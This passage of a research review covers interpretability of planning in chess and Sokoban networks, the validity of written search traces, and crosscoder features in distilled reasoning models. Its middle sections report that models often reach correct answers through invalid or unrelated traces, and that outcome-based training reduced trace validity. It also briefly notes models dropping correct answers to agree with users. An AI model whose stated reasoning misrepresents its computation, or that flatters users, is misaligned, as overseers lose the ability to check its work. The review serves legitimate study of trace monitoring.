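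They therefore taught the concepts by example. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from features they can't easily name. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary player could learn.

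The method also needs the search tree, which supplies the rejected lines, so a developer who kept only the trained network could not use it to find concepts. R1's training produced only correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Two such attempts can differ from the first sentence onward, which makes them much harder to compare step by step.

### Looking for future moves in Leela

Concepts like king safety describe the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a network also works out future moves. The paper studies the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, without the engine's search. This network had learned by imitating the search results of an earlier model. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats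 each of the board's 64 squares like a token in a language model.

In one chess puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved yet.

To test this, they used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, so that the winning move worked less well. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the changed board. If the network gave the winning move a lower probability, that square's original activations had carried information it used to choose the move.

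They applied this to about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Of the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

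One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. For each position, this head has 4,096 numbers that control how much information flows between each pair of squares. Setting the number for this pair to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much bigger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

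These three results are consistent with one another, and the two that come from interventions are stronger evidence than probes alone. However, the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several.

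*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead Leela looks and whether it considers more than one option. Leela's activations contained information about the fifth move and, faintly, the seventh, which seemed close to the limit. (These counts include the opponent's moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth.) Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good options. Disrupting the third move of one option often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it were considering both.

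But Cruz also found that the mechanism varies a lot with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out was very important when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, but much less so in other patterns. It also mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz concluded that the evidence isn't enough to distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Nobody has found a single general search procedure inside Leela.

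### Correct moves that disappear in the last layers

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that finding the right computation inside a network can be misleading. The study applies the logit lens to the same Leela network. This method feeds the activations from a middle layer into the network's final output step, which shows what move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

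The researchers collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer of Leela's network chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles under the same filters. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Their winning move is usually aggressive, often a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces it with a quiet one.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions and found that look-ahead works much as usual, which counts against the obvious explanation that it fails there. The third move's square still mattered, the same attention head carried information back from it, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

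The researchers suspected that the late layers contain a general preference for safe play, which usually helps but is wrong in these positions. When they tested this by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference does help in some positions. Weakening the preference can therefore restore the right move, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how the network implements the preference, and the researchers ran their causal tests on only one network.

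They also checked whether Leela had learned its preference for quiet moves from the search it is trained to match. On the forgotten puzzles, that search gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network would have received the right target if these positions had come up in training. Distillation had taught the network enough look-ahead to find the move, along with habits that could override that look-ahead in unfamiliar positions.

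Identifying an algorithm in a network's activations is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. Someone who had read only the look-ahead results would expect Leela to play these checkmates.

### Planning without a search to imitate

Networks can learn to plan without a search to imitate, so Leela's look-ahead may not be due to the search it imitated. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

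Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone, with no tree search and no built-in model of what its moves would do. Its network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions often form connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes seem to grow from both ends, and some change when they run into a problem. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests the agent used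 the time to improve its plan.

Researchers tested whether the agent acts on these plans by designing levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the activations for the square where it begins. With this intervention in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

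So the agent does act on these features. The intervention is quite forceful, though, because it suppresses the short route at every step. It shows that a plan placed in the activations guides the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent builds a plan by itself.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how an agent of the same design plans its routes. Each of its three layers stores its memory in 32 channels, which are grids laid out like the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 store planned routes, and researchers can read many of these without a probe. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the memory in the 59 route channels caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, while erasing the other 37 caused a 10.5% drop. Erasing 37 route channels, chosen at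 random to match the size of the other group, still caused a 41.3% drop.

The weights also show how routes form. Some weights extend a route forwards from a box, one square at a time, and others extend it backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along the route and delete its last few steps. This simple form of backtracking lets another route take over.

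The researchers then used this account to help the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which helped the agent hold longer routes in memory. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different starting points. The account is still partial, and 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

Researchers therefore understand the Sokoban agent's planning much better than Leela's, but this isn't evidence that training on search makes networks harder to interpret. Sokoban is a simpler game with no opponent, and the agent's memory is laid out like the board. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would mean training the same architecture on the same game twice, once on the results of a search and once on wins and losses alone, and comparing how much researchers could explain.

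### What carries over to language models

Leela resembles a distilled student because it learned from another model's search results. The Sokoban agent is closer to R1-Zero because both learned from rewards, and Bush and colleagues compare the agent's changes of plan to the self-correction in R1's traces. Both game-playing networks show that planning can develop in activations without anyone designing it, but not that a particular language model plans this way.

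The methods depend heavily on features of the games. In chess, a database supplies the best line of play, and a researcher can move one piece so that this line no longer works, without changing anything else. Each square has its own activations, so a researcher has an obvious place to look for a future rook move. A language model's reasoning step has no position in the text until the model writes it, so a future step has no similarly obvious location. Researchers studying language models also lack an equivalent of Stockfish's formulas, which supply hundreds of ready-made concepts to probe for.

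Leela has to fit all its look-ahead into 15 layers, which may be why its activations represent the seventh move only weakly. A reasoning model can instead write its search down. If gwern is right that successors will need to write less of their search down, the findings from Leela suggest that researchers could recover some of the unwritten look-ahead from the activations.

Something similar to the forgotten puzzles may occur in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a model's middle layers contained the correct answer and later layers replaced it, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. It is not yet known whether the same thing happens to solutions in mathematical reasoning.

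A more basic difficulty is that researchers had to know the right answer before they could look for it in the network. Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela failed because it might have been looking ahead along some other line, and they wouldn't have known which one. Sandmann and colleagues could study failures only because the puzzle database contained the solutions. For an unsolved problem, researchers have no known solution to look for inside the model.

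## Experiments with search traces that can be checked

The chess and Sokoban studies looked for search in activations. When a language model writes out a search that follows exact rules, researchers can instead check whether its trace is valid, which is nearly impossible for the long English traces of a model like R1. Several groups have trained small models to allow such checks, though their results cover only the text of the traces and not the activations.

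### Writing a search as text

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each maze cell it reaches, it records the number of moves from the start (the cost so far) and an estimate of the number of moves left to the goal (the cost to go). The estimate is usually the number of moves that would be left if there were no walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest sum of the two numbers, moves it to a closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

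Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, turned each of these operations into a line of text. The line "create 0 2 c1 c3" puts the cell at x = 0, y = 2 on the open list, with a cost so far of 1 and an estimated 3 moves to go. A "close" line moves a cell to the closed list. Take this small grid:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 2** | free | free | free |
| **y = 1** | start | wall | goal |
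| **y = 0** | free | free | wall |

Every cell that A* reaches after the start has a total of 4, so it can take them in any order. Here it tries the bottom route first:

| Trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 0 1 c0 c2 | A* lists the start |
| close 0 1 c0 c2, create 0 0 c1 c3, create 0 2 c1 c3 | It explores the start and lists two neighbours |
| close 0 0 c1 c3, create 1 0 c2 c2 | It tries the bottom route |
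| close 1 0 c2 c2 | Dead end, with walls above and to the right |
| close 0 2 c1 c3, create 1 2 c2 c2 | It turns to the top route |
| close 1 2 c2 c2, create 2 2 c3 c1 | It moves right |
| close 2 2 c3 c1, create 2 1 c4 c0 | It finds the goal |
| close 2 1 c4 c0 | It closes the goal and stops |

The plan comes after the trace: (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1).

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built a validator that replays such a trace with its own open and closed lists. Suppose a model writes the first four rows correctly, skips the fifth, and continues with "close 1 2 c2 c2". At that point the open list contains only (0, 2), so the validator rejects the trace. The model may still finish with the correct plan, and it would then receive the full outcome reward.

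The validator also rejects a line it can't parse, a move into a wall, a jump to a cell that isn't adjacent, or a plan that doesn't match the trace. Its list of errors doesn't include closing cells in the wrong order, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one solution is 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The text records each attempted operation and each return to an earlier position, but not the scores that guided the search, so a reader can see which branch the search tried next but has to guess why.

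### Training on dead ends

Both groups found that models learn more from the search than from the solution alone. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 searches, 43% of which never reached the target, and another on clean solutions to the same problems. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while the other solved 25.73%.

This bears on gwern's idea of training successors on traces without the dead ends. In Countdown, removing all of them halved accuracy, but Lehnert and colleagues shortened traces gradually without lowering performance. They sampled 32 traces per Sokoban puzzle from their model, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on these. After three rounds, the model, which they call Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of test puzzles, up from 90.8%. On those puzzles, its traces were on average 26.8%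 shorter than those of A*.

They took this as evidence of a more efficient way to search. But their filter checked only the plan and the trace length, so the shorter traces could have left out steps that a legal search needs. Valmeekam and colleagues later ran their validator on maze models from the same project and found that many correct plans followed invalid traces.

### Correct plans with invalid traces

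For their main experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters, and trained each model from random weights. Each model's only training data was therefore 500,000 mazes, each with a correct A* trace and a correct plan.

One model was trained on mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. On new mazes of this type, 79.9% of its plans were correct, and 97.7% of the correct plans followed a valid trace. The other model was trained on grids with randomly placed walls, where loops are common. Its plans were correct 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of the correct plans followed a valid trace.

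The 81.1% figure isn't very stable across training runs. The paper reports 58.9% for a second run that started from different random weights, but that may be the share of all answers that have both a correct plan and a valid trace. If so, the number to compare with 81.1% is about 91%.

In the other direction, 8.2% of the Wilson model's answers across all the test mazes had a trace that followed the rules but a plan that didn't match it.

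The researchers tested a separate model, trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes of limited difficulty, on harder problems. They measured difficulty by the length of the correct A* trace.

| Length of the correct trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens (easier than training) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
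| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The 51.8% is based on only 81 correct plans from the last group's 500 mazes, so it could easily be off by ten points. Part of the fall is due to length, since one bad line makes a whole trace invalid even if the rest is right. At five tokens per line, a trace in the training range has around 450 lines, and 87.9% validity means roughly one bad line in 3,500. At the same rate, a trace of 850 lines would be valid 78% of the time. The model did worse than that, so it made more mistakes per line on hard mazes, but still only about one in 1,300 if mistakes are independent.

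### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training problems, so that each maze kept its correct plan but got the A* trace of an unrelated maze. Models trained on this data learned to write plausible search traces for mazes other than the one they were given. None of their traces were valid, yet their plans were at least as good as those of models trained on the unshuffled traces.

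The researchers also trained all four models further with outcome-based reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek. These are the results on new mazes of the type each model trained on, with validity again measured among correct plans:

| Training mazes and traces | Correct plans, before → after | Valid traces, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.7% → 98.2% |
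| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who reads traces. The model solved far more mazes, but the extra correct plans don't fully explain the drop in validity, because the number of correct plans with a valid trace also fell. Out of 1,000 test mazes, it went from about 456 to 387, while the number with an invalid trace rose from about 106 to 504.

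The kinds of error changed too. Across all test mazes, the share of this model's traces that the validator couldn't parse fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, while the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%.

The Wilson model's traces didn't deteriorate, so the effect of outcome-based training on trace validity can vary even with the same architecture and algorithm. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but a search with missing steps may be less likely to end in a correct plan when there is only one route.

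When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded their Countdown model for correct and short solutions, the average number of arithmetic errors per trace fell from 2.2 to 0.7. This is probably because the Countdown trace contains the answer. The model gets the reward only if the search itself includes a correct route to the target, so it loses the reward if it makes a mistake on that route. In the maze experiments, the plan comes after the trace, and the reward depends only on the plan.

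### School mathematics and logical proofs

In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues repeated the test on grade-school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated word problems. One problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee, along with irrelevant facts. The task is to find the number of organs per marsh. Each sentence of the trace works out one quantity. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

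The generator specifies which quantities depend on which, so a program can check that each step uses the right inputs as well as the right arithmetic. If two quantities both equal 21 and the model uses the wrong one, the sum is right but the trace is invalid.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on correct traces of up to 15 operations. On problems with exactly 15 operations, accuracy was 98.8%, and only 0.5% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. With 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. As in the maze results, a correct answer was a less reliable sign of a valid trace on harder problems than on familiar ones.

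Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 352 didn't parse, and none contained an arithmetic error. Just over half passed every check a reader could make without consulting the problem. Most of these used a wrong input that didn't change the answer. In 234 cases the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are much more likely with only 23 possible numbers than in ordinary mathematics, so the 31.6% is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

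The study also weakens an older argument that these models plan. The benchmark's creators had noticed that their models compute only the quantities a question needs. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed everything, and it mostly computed everything too. When they kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the normal model sometimes computed steps that only the original question needed. Its traces usually had few unneeded steps partly because of its training data and the way the questions were built.

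The two studies had different results with swapped traces. In mathematics, a model trained on other problems' traces correctly answered 81.7% of problems within the training range, compared with 87.6% for a model trained without traces. On problems with 23 operations, both scored about 17%, hardly better than always answering 0. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze study, so the difference is unlikely to be due to a separate group looking for a different result.

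In _Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training_, Opedal, Re and colleagues (May 2026) fine-tuned pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to write logical proofs in English, using A* searches as examples. Each step has to state its premises and the rule it applies, which the maze format leaves out. The proof is itself the answer, and it scores zero if any step the conclusion depends on is wrong. After imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5% on ProofWriter, a standard dataset.

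This is consistent with the maze results, because here the reward depends on the steps. It shows that reinforcement learning can make traces more valid when a program can check them. DeepSeek's difficulties with scoring individual steps don't arise in formal logic, but they would with most ordinary questions.

Opedal and colleagues also trained models to imitate searches on a dataset with longer proofs and more branches. Models that imitated A* with the exact cost to go produced efficient proofs but had low accuracy. The most accurate models imitated a search with no estimate of that cost, which explores much more. Like the Countdown result, this suggests that small models struggle to learn good choices from examples that leave out the alternatives.

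### Whether a meaningless trace does any work

Swapped traces clearly helped in the Wilson mazes, where a model trained on plans alone got only 10.0% right. One explanation is that each extra token gives the network another forward pass, which it can use to work on the maze in its activations, whatever the text is about. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did almost as well with meaningless filler as with ordinary traces on a task that can be split into parallel parts.

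Filler carries no intermediate results, though, so if the depth argument is right, swapped traces should fail on problems that need long chains of steps. The mathematics model's results fit this well. It correctly answered almost all problems with up to four operations, 37% of those with ten and 20% of those with fifteen. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a grid of fixed size, while harder mathematics problems add steps.

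But extra computation is probably not the whole explanation, since swapped traces did slightly worse than no traces in mathematics. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy dipped when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped them all. Training on both kinds gives the model no reliable signal about whether a trace is worth using.

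That result also suggests that the normal models use their traces. If the model trained on random walls ignored its trace, it should have solved about as many mazes as its swapped counterpart, but it solved 56.2% and the swapped model solved 89.1%. One possible explanation is that the first model relied on its trace, so errors there led to wrong plans, while the swapped model did not rely on its trace. This is only an inference from two training runs, and a direct test would be to edit a trace halfway through and see whether the plan changes.

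An invalid trace can also help a model reach the right answer, so failing a validity test is not evidence that a trace has no effect. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of only the first few sentences. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, but the model still got 74.9% of 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% without a trace. With 10% scrambled, it matched the normal model even on the hardest problems. The scrambled traces still contained the names, the numbers and several readable steps, which the model could evidently use.

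### From tiny models to pretrained ones

A model trained from scratch on mazes learns what "close" means only from its training data. A pretrained model has already learned how words relate to each other and to the problem, so it may use a meaningful trace more easily and be less able to ignore one.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, using A* traces written as English sentences. They report that the results are largely consistent with those of the small models, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the untrained base model. But the fairer comparison is with the same model trained on plans alone:

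| Test mazes | No traces | Swapped traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 78.2% | 76.6% | 99.3% |
| Open caves | 61.5% | 38.1% | 53.4% |

Swapped traces never helped here, and they lowered performance considerably in open caves. Correct traces added 21 points on the depth-first mazes, where every correct plan had a valid trace. In the caves, which looked least like the training mazes, even correct traces lowered performance, and only a third of the correct plans had valid traces. This larger model therefore didn't reproduce the maze study's most surprising result, though its traces were again less often valid on unfamiliar problems.

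However, the same research group fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models on question answering and found that incorrect traces could lead to better answers than correct ones. Those questions may need so few steps that the model could answer them without a useful trace.

### The case against reading traces as thought

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use these experiments to argue that researchers should stop calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the text improves answers and may sometimes have a meaning people can follow. But they think any such meaning may be an accident of training on human writing, and that users can't rely on it.

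Their main evidence comes from the maze experiments, in which models produced correct plans after invalid traces, training on irrelevant traces still worked, and rewarding correct answers didn't reliably fix invalid steps. They add that no theory links the meaning of a trace to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. They also argue that when R1 writes "aha", nothing has changed inside it that corresponds to a person's sudden insight, and the next forward pass differs only in having one more token as input.

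They also think that human-sounding traces are dangerous because they create false trust. They cite their own studies, in which traces made users more willing to accept wrong answers. They advise checking the solution rather than the trace, and letting developers optimise the trace for accuracy alone, even if it stops being language.

The argument about "aha" is weaker than the rest because, before the model produced that word, its activations may already have encoded that the previous line contained an error.

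The best reply to the wider argument is that showing what a model can do after training on meaningless traces doesn't show that a model trained on meaningful traces ignores their meaning. On problems that needed many steps in a row, swapped traces didn't help, while correct ones raised scores by 40 points or more. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati himself, conclude that the content of a trace matters for harder problems. They also accept that monitoring can be useful when traces are imperfect.

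The experiments show that neither a correct answer nor a tidy trace is good evidence that the steps are right, especially on problems harder than those in training. They do not establish whether pretrained reasoning models depend on what they write.

Checking solutions instead of traces, as advised, can also miss failures. A verifier that checks only the answer would accept the output of the model that copied 77 from the answer key. Many tasks also have no verifier, and for those the trace may be the only thing a person can check. If developers followed the advice and optimised the trace for accuracy alone, people might no longer be able to use it to check the model's work.

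## Features found in distilled models

A validator can check the steps of a search trace, but researchers have to study activations to find out what the network computed while writing them. Most have used models distilled from R1, so their findings are about models trained by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder reads the activations of two models on the same text and describes both with one set of features. Call the original model A and the distilled model B, and write a(A) and a(B) for their activations at the same layer and token. The crosscoder first computes how active each feature is:

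f = ReLU( E(A) a(A) + E(B) a(B) + c )

The crosscoder learns E(A), E(B) and c in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f has one entry, fₖ, for each feature, and both models share it. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations by adding up directions:

â(A) = Σₖ fₖ dₖ(A) + b(A)

â(B) = Σₖ fₖ dₖ(B) + b(B)

So each feature has one level of activity but two directions, one for each model. The terms b(A) and b(B) are fixed offsets. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

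L = ‖a(A) − â(A)‖² + ‖a(B) − â(B)‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ ( ‖dₖ(A)‖ + ‖dₖ(B)‖ )

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs the activations. The last term, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that favours few features with short directions.

The length of a feature's direction, called its decoder norm, suggests how much a model uses that feature. If only the distilled model uses it, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking the original model's direction to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by comparing the two lengths:

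r = ‖dₖ(B)‖ / ‖dₖ(A)‖

normalised ratio = r / (1 + r)

If a feature's direction is equally long in both models, r is 1 and the normalised ratio is 0.5, so the feature counts as shared. If the direction is four times as long in the distilled model, the normalised ratio is 4/5 = 0.8. The normalised ratio is 1 for a feature found only in the distilled model and 0 for one found only in the original.

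### Qwen before and after distillation

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with their R1-distilled versions. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on activations from halfway through each network. They used 400 million tokens of text, half from R1's traces on mathematics, science and code, and half from general text.

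Most features had a ratio close to 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both ends of the range. The average ratio was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which Baek and Tegmark took as a hint that larger students develop more features of their own.

Baek and Tegmark had GPT-4o-mini label the 100 features most specific to the distilled models and the 100 most specific to the original model. The distilled models' features included one for self-reflection, active where a reasoning trace expresses self-doubt and includes the word "wait", and one for verification, active where a calculation is checked. Some of the original model's features were also active in reasoning passages. Baek and Tegmark think these respond only to the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the original model correct itself more often.

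They then tested whether the features affect what the models write. They sorted reasoning into four kinds by its typical words: "wait" for self-reflection, "therefore" and "thus" for deduction, "alternatively" for alternatives, and "but" and "however" for contrast. For each kind, they set features to zero if they were often active on those words and had a ratio above 0.5. The distilled models' scores for the words dropped significantly, while the original models' scores hardly changed.

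This is good evidence that the features help the students produce these words, but weaker evidence of a difference between the models, because how the features were selected partly creates that difference. A ratio above 0.5 means that the feature's direction vector is longer in the student, so setting the feature to zero removes more from the student's activations than from the original model's.

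Asked "What is 5-1?", a distilled student normally answered after a few sentences. When Baek and Tegmark steered it by adding a single feature's direction, it tried coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and twice arrived at 1 instead of 4 along the way. Steering with another feature made the thinking shorter. Asked to continue 16, 32, 48, the unsteered student found 64 and then produced several paragraphs of doubts about it, while the steered one checked the differences and answered. These are single examples, without average lengths or accuracies over many questions.

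Their last test was about how the models arrange ordinary words. If a model represents "man is to woman as king is to queen" neatly, the activations for the four words should form a parallelogram. With E₁ to E₄ for these activations, reduced to 20 dimensions, the error is

‖E₁ − E₂ − E₃ + E₄‖ / √( ‖E₁‖² + ‖E₂‖² + ‖E₃‖² + ‖E₄‖² )

A perfect parallelogram scores 0, and four vectors at right angles to each other score 1. The original model generally did better at 1.5 billion parameters. The distilled model began to do better as size increased, and at 14 billion it outperformed the original on every type of word relation tested.

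Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger students build better-organised representations. But they compared only three sizes, and size wasn't the only difference, because DeepSeek made the two smaller students from Qwen's mathematics models and the largest from a general one. Well-organised representations of single words are also weak evidence that anyone can follow the student's reasoning in its activations.

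### Shared features that look new

The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the tuned model when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

One source of error is shrinkage, which can make a shared feature look unique to the student. Suppose both models contain the same direction, with strength 0.5 in the original and 2 in the student, so the true ratio is 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8. With fₖ and λ set to 1, the crosscoder's learned length d for the original minimises (0.5 − d)² + d, which gives d = 0. For the student, it minimises (2 − d)² + d, which gives d = 1.5. The measured ratio is then 1.5/(0 + 1.5) = 1, as if the original model lacked the feature.

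A crosscoder may split a concept that both models share into two features, one for each model. The sparsity penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for two features with one direction each as for one feature with two directions.

To test whether a feature that seems exclusive to the tuned model really is, Minder and colleagues took the tuned model's direction for that feature and calculated how much of it best explained each model's activations. If the amount for the original model is close to zero, the feature is specific to the tuned one, but if the two amounts are similar, both models have it. They tried this on Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The standard crosscoder had found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, and most failed the test. The team saw similar effects in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical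 knowledge.

A crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text gave much better results, and most of its exclusive features passed. Among its 3,176 features with the highest ratios, adding the higher-ratio half to the original model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response. Adding the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the ratio didn't identify the features that mattered for closing the gap.

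Baek and Tegmark used the standard penalty and didn't run this check, so we don't know how many of their distinctive features the original Qwen models already had. Their higher average for the largest model is also uncertain, because the distilled model's activations could be larger overall. Minder and colleagues found this in Gemma's chat model, where it raised the ratio even for shared features.

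Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, proposed another remedy, a crosscoder with separate blocks of features for each model and for what the models share. They report that it isolates exclusive features better than the standard design. But researchers have to choose the block sizes in advance, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how much the models differ.

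### What happens just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, also used a standard crosscoder to compare the 8-billion-parameter Llama student with its original at layer 15. They looked for features that changed the probability that the next word would be "wait", rather than selecting features by the ratio.

Testing all 32,768 features one by one would have been slow, so they used an approximation:

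effect of feature k ≈ fₖ × ( dₖ(B) · g )

The vector g measures how the probability of "wait" responds to small changes in the activations. If a feature's activity is 2 and each unit of its direction raises the probability by 0.03, its effect is about +0.06. The researchers averaged each feature's effect over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

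The promoters were mostly about the words themselves. They were active on "wait" and "but", and steering with them often produced "WaitWait…". The suppressors were more varied, and some were active at the end of a line of reasoning or on a final answer. The researchers steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths on a problem about three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model concluded, started over, repeated "I don't know" or switched to writing about the news.

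They also steered with four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Another language model scored, from 1 to 100, how well the result matched the behaviour expected from the feature's label.

| Feature | Role | Accuracy (81% without steering) | Median change in length | Match with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppresses "wait" | 84% | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Suppresses "wait" | 81% | +39% | 58 |
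| 25929 | Suppresses "wait" | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Promotes "wait" | 61% | +45% | 36 |

With only 100 problems, changes of two or three points could easily be chance, but the drop to 61% is too large for that. All four features made the traces longer, and none clearly improved the answers. Only one label predicted the new behaviour well, although Troitskii and colleagues think the judge's scores were too low.

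### Reasoning features or cue words

Other researchers train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the student and search it for features related to reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, 2026) trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the same Llama student. They picked ten words that are much more common in R1's traces than in ordinary written solutions, such as "maybe", "but" and "wait". They scored each feature by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of these words, and gave higher scores to features active around many of the ten. They inspected the top 200 by hand and judged that 46 clearly represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

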